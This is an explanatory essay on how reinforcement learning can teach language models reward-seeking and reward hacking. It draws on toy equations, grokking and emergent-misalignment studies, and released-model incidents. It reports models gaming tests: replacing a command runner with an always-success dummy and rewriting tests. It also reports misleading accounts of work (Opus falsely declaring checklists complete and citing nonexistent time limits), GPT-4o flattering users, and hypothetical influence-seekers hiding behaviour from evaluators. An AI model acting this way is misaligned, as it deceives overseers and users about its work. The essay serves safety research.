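Here r_t is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in such an episode has the same return, so a model that seeks return behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. The two can behave differently when rewards arrive at several points. Redwood Research thinks the return-seeker might be less dangerous, because a single action is rarely enough to seize control and the model has less reason to coordinate its actions.

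A third member, the influence-seeker, aims to keep shaping the model's behaviour after training, even at the expense of reward. This aim can survive selection better than reward-seeking because developers test models before release and may discard or retrain those that misbehave, even if they score well. In what researchers call an honest test, developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker that believes the offer accepts it, while an influence-seeker declines to avoid exposure.

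The same difference could appear with the security scanner. A reward-seeking assistant would label its own code as third-party to get the higher score. An influence-seeking one that expected the developers to inspect its files might label them truthfully and accept a lower score, as a model with the intended goal would.

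## How varied must training be before the general strategy wins?

As training grows more varied, a general habit of pleasing the grader, or reward-seeking, may overtake narrow habits. Whether it does depends on how often the model thinks about its grader at the start, how much those thoughts help, how quickly narrow habits catch up and how far a lesson from one task carries over to others. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 post, builds these quantities into a toy model (a deliberately simple set of equations) to explore how many training environments, each a family of tasks with its own grader, reward-seeking needs to overtake narrow habits. Apollo Research's *We Need A Science of Scheming* had sketched similar curves in January 2026, warning that they were not predictions about real systems.

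### The equations

The toy model divides attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and act on that reasoning, and those that do not. In environment *i*, p_i is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S_i is the average reward that such attempts earn, and L_i is the average reward of all other attempts. The post calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill. The expected reward is

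R_i = p_i S_i + (1 − p_i) L_i

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the log-odds of each: z_i for p_i, x_i for S_i and y_i for L_i. The update rules below are a reconstruction from the post's verbal description, assuming ordinary policy-gradient training:

rate of change of z_i = Σ_j T_ij × p_j(1 − p_j)(S_j − L_j)

rate of change of x_i = a × Σ_j U_ij × p_j × S_j(1 − S_j)

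rate of change of y_i = b × Σ_j V_ij × (1 − p_j) × L_j(1 − L_j)

The first rule is the earlier formula for hard-coding, summed over environments. Reward-seeking grows where it earns more than the alternative. Under the other two rules, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and the improvement slows as the skill nears full reward. The post calls *a* and *b* learnabilities, meaning how fast each skill improves with practice. T, U and V measure transfer. Each is 1 within an environment and usually smaller between environments.

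"Local skill" covers everything a model does without thinking about reward, from honest programming to reflexive hard-coding. The post's author adds in a reply to a comment that a reward-seeker might behave well in a new situation, for instance by asking what a good grader would want. The toy model therefore describes how common reasoning about reward becomes, and we need a separate argument to connect that reasoning to exploits.

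### One environment

Reward-seeking starts out rare and can win in two ways. First, it may start with higher skill than the local strategy (S above L) and spread before the local skill catches up. For example, the attempt that considered the security scanner's settings scored 1, while ordinary attempts scored 0.6. If ordinary attempts also come to score 1, training stops pushing the model to think about the scanner, however common such thinking has become by then.

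Alternatively, reward-seeking may begin with no advantage but improve fast enough to gain one soon. But at log-odds of −6, only about one attempt in 400 is reward-seeking, so the local skill gets about 400 times as much practice. If the two skills start at the same level, the reward-seeking skill has to improve about 400 times as much per attempt just to keep pace.

### Many environments

*Physics of RL* next considers N identical environments that all influence one another equally. If the tendency to reason about reward transfers at rate c, each environment receives its own push plus a fraction c of the push from each of the others, which multiplies the total by 1 + c(N − 1). If local skills transfer at rate d, they improve faster by a factor of 1 + d(N − 1). Extra environments help reward-seeking in this race to the extent that the first factor outgrows the second:

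relative boost = (1 + c(N − 1)) / (1 + d(N − 1))

With c at 0.1, d at zero and 21 environments, the boost is 3. If d equals c, variety gives no boost. If d is above zero but smaller than c, the boost never exceeds c/d, however many environments the developers add. The reward-seeking skill can also transfer, and according to the post, variety helps most when it transfers especially well.

The post's main result assumes that reward-seeking starts with an advantage, that reasoning about reward transfers well and that local skills hardly transfer. Under those conditions, training on more environments can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary past which reward-seeking wins is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required number of environments by about the same factor.

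The author then let the environments differ in starting skill, in how easily they could be learned and in how similar they were to one another, with more transfer between similar ones. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments gave the same kind of line for three ways of spreading the environments out. The author rescaled distances to keep the numbers manageable, so only the slopes of these lines mean much, and a developer cannot use the lines to judge whether 50 environments are safe or 5,000 are dangerous.

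### An illustrative break-even point

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how sensitive the answer is. Suppose reward-seeking starts at log-odds of −6, and its advantage in one environment adds 2 before the local skill catches up. Each further environment adds a tenth of that, 0.2, through transfer. Reward-seeking reaches even odds when

−6 + 2 + 0.2 × (N − 1) = 0

which gives N = 21. If local skills also transfer, they catch up sooner everywhere, so the total gain is divided by 1 + d(N − 1).

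| Transfer of reward-seeking | Transfer of local skills | Environments to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 21 |
| 5% | None | 41 |
| 1% | None | 201 |
| 10% | 1% | 30 |
| 10% | 2% | 51 |
| 10% | 3% | 201 |
| 10% | 4% | Never |

The last row follows from the ceiling on the boost. Reward-seeking needs three times the gain it gets from one environment, which is impossible if local skills transfer more than a third as well as reward-seeking does. A modest error in measuring transfer could therefore change the prediction from reward-seeking winning at 30 environments to it never winning.

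The illustration understates how many environments a rare strategy needs, because it adds the same 2 however rare reward-seeking is at the start. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer lowers its log-odds by 2.3, which raises the break-even point from 21 environments to only 33. In the reconstructed equations, the push also shrinks as p does, so a strategy that starts ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments.

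### Costs and shared skills

The toy model assigns no penalty to reasoning about reward. One reader of the post objected that it should, and that a model would not learn to seek reward if doing so only relied on local skill that the model could develop further instead. In the illustration, a penalty that halved the gain from each environment would raise the break-even point from 21 environments to 51. If the penalty were larger than the gain, adding environments would make reasoning about reward less common.

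Having to work out what the grader wants may be only a small disadvantage when training does not penalise long reasoning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a late training version of OpenAI's o3 that repeatedly worked through nearly every plausible reading of how a task was graded. It even decoded a hint about the reward written in brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read. The length of this reasoning evidently did not stop the model from doing it. Penalising length would make the disadvantage larger.

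The toy model also treats the two skills as separate, so practice at ordinary programming does not improve attempts that reason about reward. The author considers this unrealistic and suggests a version in which local skills help reward-seeking attempts but not the reverse, which would make reward-seeking easier to reach. But reward-seeking could also improve local skills when an exploit it discovered becomes a reflex.

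The most doubtful assumption is that local skills hardly transfer. One reader pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 problems from one coding environment with training on 5,000 problems from each of four. The varied training gave significantly better results on benchmarks outside the training domain. Varied training evidently strengthens ordinary skills too, which helps the intended goal. The assumption is more plausible for narrow tricks that fit a single grader.

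### Comparisons with real training

*Physics of RL* does not test its equations on a language model. The author thinks existing training runs are too complicated for testing individual assumptions, and proposes small experiments instead. Researchers would set up training so that reasoning about reward gives a model a known advantage, and raise the model's initial tendency to reason that way. They would train it on single environments and measure transfer to the others. They would then train on larger sets of environments and see whether reward-seeking wins even when the initial tendency is lower.

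*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this question, although its experiment did not involve reasoning about graders. The researchers trained small language models on millions of simulated puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers made this switch rare in the initial training data, then applied reinforcement learning to nine such pairs of tools and obstacles.

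In 53 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool on all nine obstacles. In 138 it learned to switch on none, and in only 19 did it learn to switch on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. So a general strategy can spread to obstacles where training never rewarded it directly.

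Whether a run learned the switch depended on how many groups of attempts contained at least one successful switch. With about 35 such groups expected, the odds of learning it were even. When the switch appeared in one in 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it on the original training budget, and training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half. At one in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times as much training. Based on the 35-group threshold, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds, which is consistent with the proportional relationship in the reconstructed equations.

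However, variety was not essential in the puzzles. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all ten. Persisting with the key after two failures never becomes as good as switching, so repetition keeps rewarding the general strategy. In *Physics of RL*, a local habit eventually does as well as the general strategy in a familiar environment, and only new environments restore the general strategy's advantage. The puzzle experiment therefore supports the claims about transfer and about strategies that start out rare, but it does not test whether the general strategy outcompetes local habits.

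In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) study a setting closer to real reward hacking. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes, and fitted a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct, hacking or other answer to each prompt, including how what happens on one prompt can shift the chances on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted when hacking would reach half of all attempts in a larger one. The typical error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate based on five actual runs of each training set-up.

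A few quantities, together with transfer between tasks, can describe how hacking spreads in a real language model. Some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach the halfway point, so the initial rate of hacking alone was not enough to predict its spread. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard made hacking worse. *Physics of RL* trains on every environment at once, though its author reports that an informal version with increasing difficulty gave similar conclusions. Deng and colleagues classify answers by behavior, so their simulator cannot distinguish a reflex from reasoning about the grader.

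### How early strategies lock in

When two strategies earn the same reward, the one a model tries first can win simply because it was first. Geodesic, an AI safety organisation based in Cambridge in the UK, published a toy model of this in 2026. It covers a single task, and training changes the score behind each strategy's probability in proportion to

probability of the strategy × (its reward − average reward)

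Suppose the assistant solves a task by ordinary means in 10 percent of attempts and by reasoning about the grader in 1 percent, and fails in the rest. Both successful strategies earn full reward, but training reinforces the ordinary one ten times as much because it appears ten times as often. By the time failures have fallen to 1 percent, reasoning about the grader has dropped to roughly 0.4 percent of attempts, and the ordinary strategy is about 250 times as common. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that, among strategies that share the top reward, the ratio of a likelier strategy's probability to a less likely one's keeps growing.

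They also trained a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent and its accuracy on B fell from 40 percent to zero, even though the questions differed only in their label. Alice earned more reward than Bob here, so the experiment shows that training can select between existing strategies, but it doesn't test the tie-breaking effect.

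A head start offers less protection when the rewards differ. Geodesic considers an honest strategy that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and an exploit that always works. If honest attempts start out ten times as common as exploits, training strongly favours them at first. Once they dominate, the average reward approaches 0.8, so honest attempts get almost no further reinforcement, while the exploit still earns 0.2 more than average. With enough training the exploit wins, though a run may end before that happens. Chance also matters, because real training uses a limited sample of attempts. A few early exploits can send one run towards hacking while another from the same starting point stays honest.

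When different motives earn the same reward, lock-in gives developers an opportunity. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that they may be able to influence why a model takes a successful action without reducing its reward, so training would be less likely to undo their work. The post acknowledges that existing experiments do not isolate this effect. Varied training could also remove the opportunity. If a new grader has a flaw that only reward-seeking attempts exploit, those attempts earn more reward, and the other motive's head start begins to erode. Geodesic's equations cover only one task, so they don't show how quickly that would happen.

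## When do neural networks replace many special cases with one rule?

Researchers have seen small neural networks switch from memorising cases to applying a general rule. The best-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. Their networks first learned the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, they began to get the new ones right. Reinforcement learning might produce a similar switch if a model can treat individual exploits as the cases and "work out what the grader rewards" as the rule.

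### Grokking and the cost of memorising

The standard task is modular addition, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible sums. It can store each answer separately or learn a rule that covers every sum.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule in 2023. The network turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

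cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w sets how far round the circle each step goes. Angles wrap round just as the sums do. The part of the network that computes this rule grew smoothly during training, even though accuracy on new sums jumped.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why the rule wins. Their networks minimised

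total loss = prediction error + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖, the parameter norm, measures the overall size of the parameters. The second term is called weight decay, and α sets its strength. Once every answer is right, the network can still reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, but that takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore favours whichever mechanism gives the same output strength for a smaller parameter norm. The rule is slower to learn, so memorising comes first and the rule takes over later.

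Which mechanism is cheaper depends on the number of cases. Suppose storing one sum costs 2 units and the rule costs 200 units however many sums it covers. With 50 training sums, memorising costs 100 units and is the cheaper option. With 1,000 sums it costs 2,000, ten times as much as the rule. The two break even at

critical dataset size = cost of the rule / cost per memorised case = 100 sums

Varma and colleagues confirmed that networks that had to memorise random answers needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, while networks that used the rule did not. The increase need not be linear.

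The theory also predicted that a network could lose the rule after learning it. When the researchers took networks that had learned the rule and continued training them on a small enough subset of the sums, accuracy on the rest fell to nearly zero, an effect they called ungrokking. Near the critical size, a few runs settled on a mixture of the rule and memorization, and one of them got 83 percent of new sums right.

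If the theory holds for the coding assistant, each new flawed grader would make separate habits less efficient to keep, until a general strategy became more efficient. Further training on only a few graders could turn the general strategy back into separate habits.

### Later work on grokking

Weight decay now looks less central. Varma and colleagues knew that networks can grok without it, but more slowly, and they guessed that something else in training also favours efficient mechanisms. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes many failures to grok without weight decay to rounding errors. As the network's outputs become extreme, the computer can no longer represent the small differences that drive learning. With a more stable calculation, networks grokked without any weight decay. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports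 a comparison that controlled for parameter norm and concludes that the immediate precursor of generalisation is a change in how the network represents its inputs, not a change in the norm.

The finding that the number of cases matters has held up better. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) trained networks under 384 combinations of settings. Doubling the data cut the time to generalisation by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only about 1.2. Weight decay still mattered in these networks, with a sharp boundary near 1.0 between settings that grokked and those that did not. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the process as a race between memorising and generalising. The model size at which the two take equally long correlates with the size at which grokking begins, although the prediction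 is consistently off.

A network can improve suddenly without replacing stored cases with a rule. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces the same sudden, delayed improvement in a linear network that cannot memorise its training data, and suggests that "grokking" may cover several phenomena.

### How many tasks before a model stops relying on a list?

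The sums in a grokking experiment all belong to one task, whereas different graders are more like different tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks directly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on problems of the form

y = w · x + noise

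where w is a hidden list of eight numbers. The model saw up to 16 inputs, with the answers to the earlier ones, and had to predict each next answer. Every problem used one of M hidden lists fixed before training. The model could memorise all M lists and work out which one it faced, or it could learn ridge regression, a standard method that estimates w from the examples and works for lists it has never seen.

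With up to about 64 tasks, the model relied on the lists it had memorised and did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression, a more general method. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on each task made the model more dependent on its memorised lists. Above it, more training made the model more general, even though memorising would have given lower error on the training tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. A smaller model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

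Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, revised part of this account. They describe the model as a weighted mixture of the two methods, with weights that change during training:

log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × (advantage in fit) − (extra complexity)

Here N is the amount of training, and γ and α are constants fitted to the data (this α is unrelated to weight decay). Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the simpler general method leads. But memorising fits the training tasks better, and that advantage grows with training. The model can therefore generalise for a while and then revert to the tasks it memorised. Raventós and colleagues had reported that above the threshold a model only becomes more general with training, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. As tasks were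 added, the delay before this switch grew faster than the number of tasks.

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of fit is reward. A reward-seeking assistant that occasionally misjudges a familiar grader gets slightly less reward from it than an assistant with a well-tuned habit. Long training on a fixed set of graders could then bring the habits back, much as local skills catch up in the toy model of environment diversity. Wider networks also memorised more in these experiments, apparently because complexity was less of a disadvantage for them. This counts against the argument that larger models will prefer general strategies, unless their developers also keep adding new graders.

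### Narrow and general ways to give bad advice

Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general, is a closer comparison than sums and regression problems, which provide little evidence about a model's character. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) credits Soligo and colleagues with showing that models learn the general form much more easily than the narrow form.

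Soligo, Turner and colleagues finetuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and harmful or hostile answers to about 40 percent of general questions. The researchers had difficulty training a second model to give bad advice only about medicine. When they added good advice on other subjects, the general misbehaviour persisted even with bad medical advice making up just a sixth of the data. When they diluted the bad advice enough to remove the general misbehaviour, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

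They succeeded by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers on non-medical subjects, measured by KL divergence from the original chat model. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers compared narrow and general solutions to the same medical data for three kinds of small add-on to the network, from a single vector to a larger set of adapter weights.

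To measure efficiency, they scaled each add-on up and down and recorded its error on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower error with a smaller parameter norm, and it still had the lower error when each solution was at its best size. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into each add-on:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where x is the learned add-on, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution got worse faster at every noise level. Finally, they removed the penalty from the narrow model and continued training on the medical data. It drifted back to the general solution.

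One proposed explanation is that a narrow model, which gives bad advice only on medical questions, has to distinguish those questions from others, and a few mistakes can greatly increase its training error. Suppose a general model, which gives bad advice on every topic, assigns each bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9. Its average error, measured by the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.11. Suppose the narrow model does equally well on 19 questions out of 20 but misclassifies the last as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.01. Its average error is 0.33, three times as high. The general model avoids this extra error because it doesn't need to classify the questions.

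The number of examples mattered here too. The researchers could get a narrow model without any penalty by training repeatedly on a small set of different examples, about four for one small adapter and 15 to 25 for a larger one. This looks like a critical dataset size, although these models gave bad medical advice much less often and some answered in Mandarin.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a narrow solution would be easier to reach under different learning-rate schedules, which set the size of the training steps over time. They trained a larger model on risky financial advice, and no schedule produced substantially better general behaviour at a similar or lower training error. All the runs may have found the same solution, so a narrow one could still exist. The team also found that training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though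 less than training on the most downvoted ones. Almost any finetuning may weaken earlier safety training, so some of the broad misalignment may not come from the model adopting a generally bad character.

The change also may not be sudden. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between risky and safe financial advice in training. A misaligned model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples and then resist further misalignment. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Earlier work had linked abrupt changes inside the network to the onset of misalignment, but in this study they did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

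Researchers also disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents the spread. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of this disagreement to the standard test, whose results change substantially when its prompts are longer. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalisation as an open question.

### Would exploits merge in the same way?

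The medical experiment supports one part of the case for merging. Training can favour a general solution over a narrow one, even when it rewards only the narrow behaviour, if the model can already represent the general solution easily. Language models already contain information about tests and examiners, so a general strategy might be easy to add. If so, it would take fewer exploits for training to favour that strategy.

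But reinforcement learning may not push a model to make this change. A network can grok after it has answered every training question correctly because it can still reduce its error by becoming more confident, and weight decay favours doing so with smaller weights. A model trained on group-relative rewards, however, learns nothing from a task once all its attempts earn full reward. If three habits already earn full reward on all the training tasks, little would push the model to replace them with one rule except weight decay, if developers use it, or gradient descent's built-in bias towards simpler solutions.

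Penalties for drifting from the starting model could also favour habits. In the medical experiment, the general solution had a smaller parameter norm than the narrow one, but it changed the model's answers about twice as much, as measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions. Training that penalises drift but not parameter size might therefore lead to the narrow solution.

Mistakes about when to apply a habit also matter less in training on rewards than in finetuning. If the reward is 1 for each bad answer, the general model in the earlier example gets an average reward of 0.90 and the narrow model gets 0.86. The narrow model's reward is only about 5 percent lower, whereas its error in finetuning was three times as large as the general model's. Training on rewards would still favour the general model, but much less strongly.

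If there are only a few exploits, learning a separate habit for each may take less capacity than learning a general strategy of pleasing the grader. This depends on the number of different flaws, regardless of how many problems share them. Developers cannot use the thresholds from sums and regression to work out how many flaws are too many, because nobody has measured how much capacity a habit or a grader-pleasing strategy takes in a large language model.

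A network can also learn rules that each cover some exploits but not all. For example, a coding assistant could learn "fit whatever tests are visible" or "agree with whoever is judging". According to Varma and colleagues, grokking is sharp because modular addition has only a memorising solution and a general one. A coding assistant might instead merge its exploits one family at a time, and never reach a strategy that covers all of them.

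A rule that covered every known exploit might not refer to a grader. It could be a drive for apparent success, or even a single trick. In one training run, researchers gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b tests that they expected it could evade only by reasoning about each case. The model instead learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success, which defeated all the tests.

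### Has anyone seen exploits merge?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether separately learned exploits suddenly merge into one strategy. Such a test would train a model on a growing number of unrelated grading flaws and regularly try it on flaws kept out of training. If the exploits merged, the model should at some point get better at exploiting the unfamiliar flaws, and disabling one shared mechanism should then weaken all the familiar exploits.

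A sharp rise in reward hacking is not enough to show that a model has replaced many special cases with one rule, because a single exploit can produce the same rise. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that secretly gave a small model extra reward for using an arbitrary word, such as "silver". Use of the word stayed near zero, then climbed to about half of all answers in roughly 20 steps. The policy-gradient formula predicts this shape because it contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and this factor is largest when p is one half. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports another delayed rise, in models that could rewrite their own tests and had only this one kind of exploit to learn. The models tried to rewrite the tests for about 10 steps without success, went back to solving the problems,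 and then returned to rewriting tests after about step 25, this time successfully.

The closest evidence is in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026). The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three flaws, which let the model submit an object that compares as equal to any answer, end the test program early, or add a file that changes how the tests run. At set points in training, they also showed the model finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. The model passed their threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the tests' verdict at step 47 and for identifying exploits at step 103. It began hacking frequently only at about step 164. As with the rule for modular addition, the model gained relevant knowledge before its behaviour changed.

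The researchers then took a copy of the model that was already hacking and blocked two of the three exploits. Within 60 training steps, the model used the remaining exploit in 49 to 61 percent of its attempts, depending on which one was left. It could have redirected a general strategy, or it could equally have learned three separate habits, of which training now rewarded only one, since all three exploits had been available from the start.

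Measurements inside the network point more towards something shared. Beigi and colleagues found patterns of activity that tracked the model's judgements about correctness, test verdicts and exploits. On a type of exploit the researchers hadn't used to derive them, the patterns distinguished high-scoring cases from low-scoring ones 81 to 86 percent of the time (chance is 50). Removing all three patterns cut hacking by 26 percentage points and lowered ordinary coding accuracy only from 61 to 59 percent. It also reduced partly correct solutions that happened to pass the flawed tests, so the patterns may contribute to more than exploits. The model could have acquired this shared knowledge of tests gradually and used it in three separate habits.

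## What have feedback errors left behind in released models?

A company trains a model with many graders at once, and often learns of a reward error only when users notice odd behaviour. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, an updated GPT-4o flattered users, and Anthropic's Claude Opus models exaggerated their achievements. These cases fall at different points between a local quirk and a general disposition.

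### The goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the model's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). The increases did not look alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one.

This time OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

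The instructions explained part of this. To find the rest, OpenAI compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that mentioned neither. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect under the advantage formula given earlier, because the formula divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose four equally good answers score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, and only the last mentions a goblin. Its advantage is about +1.7, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Real answers also differ in quality, which would weaken the effect. OpenAI has not said which formula it used.

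The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. Suppose the rate doubled from 78 to 156 per 10,000 answers with the instructions, and from 1 to 2 without them. Doubling any small probability adds about the same amount to its log-odds, so the same change in both contexts could produce both rises. The model may have learned to say "goblin" more often everywhere, starting from a much higher rate when it had the Nerdy instructions.

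Reused training data could then spread the habit further. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, some of which earlier models wrote. When OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool Codex never to talk about such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin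 obsession may be hilarious*).

A strictly local quirk would have appeared only under the Nerdy instructions, so the spread of goblins to other responses counts against the simplest version of the local account. It counts even more against the idea that the model was working out what its grader would reward, because such a model would have mentioned goblins only where the Nerdy reward applied.

*the goblins are the paperclips* (2026) compares the case to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclips at the world's expense, because the Nerdy reward "leaked" beyond its intended setting. The comparison fits the leak, but Bostrom's AI also plans and gathers resources to reach its goal, and OpenAI describes neither behavior. OpenAI also doesn't report two tests that could have looked for a motive. The first is to tell a model that its grader now dislikes creatures and see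 whether the goblins disappear. The second is to check whether versions of the model that mention goblins more often are quicker to exploit unrelated reward errors.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The reward error behind GPT-4o's flattery affected far more of the model's work. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update trained partly with a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

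OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's system prompt two days after the release and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account added that several changes that looked beneficial individually had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

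0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Training favours honesty when the weight w is below one third and flattery when it is above. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but a modest change in them could shift training from honesty to flattery even if no individual signal got worse.

The behaviour's breadth could come from either a general drive to please or a simple habit of agreeing, because users rate answers on every subject and the faulty signal could reward agreeableness almost anywhere. The two explanations differ when a user who dislikes flattery asks for blunt criticism. A model with the habit would keep agreeing, whereas a model seeking each user's approval would become blunt. OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. That would fit both a model that adapts to its users and one that agrees out of habit and has more personal detail to draw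 on.

The ratings may also have strengthened several habits at once. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with a user's false claim from praising the user. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally, and concludes that sycophancy is not "a single, functionally unified behavior". *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of users' work, often without the model changing its position. If agreement and praise were also separate in GPT-4o, correcting its agreement with false claims might have left its praise unchanged. The rollback doesn't show whether this is true, because OpenAI replaced the whole model with an earlier version rather than retraining the faulty one.

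### Overselling in Claude Opus

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a much more varied set of faults. Greenblatt had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects with little supervision. Anthropic has since released newer models.

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its tasks could be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its summary, the model described this as preserving backward compatibility. In another case, an AI ran a set-up script that failed with error messages and reported only that the job was done. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task.

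Greenblatt tentatively reads these faults as "relatively general apparent-success-seeking", a drive to seem to have done well, combined with narrower bad habits. Greenblatt suspects the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, where a grader may reward work that only looks complete. Greenblatt also thinks a messy mix of motives that did well in training drives much of the behaviour, perhaps most of it, so this is not a pure version of the general account.

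Greenblatt's attempts to stop the models from finishing early offer some evidence for a general drive. Opus 4.5 often ignored instructions to be thorough. When Greenblatt made it use a checklist and a separate AI reviewer, it cited time constraints that did not exist. When it had to declare the checklist complete before it could finish, it sometimes did so falsely. A model following a fixed routine would be less likely to keep finding new ways around the rules.

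The timing of the stops fits a narrower habit than a general drive to please the grader. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Opus 4.6, whose window was five times as large, tended to stop much later. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long attempts or cut them off, which would teach a model to stop at a certain length even if it had no drive to look successful. This explains the stopping better than it explains the misleading reports.

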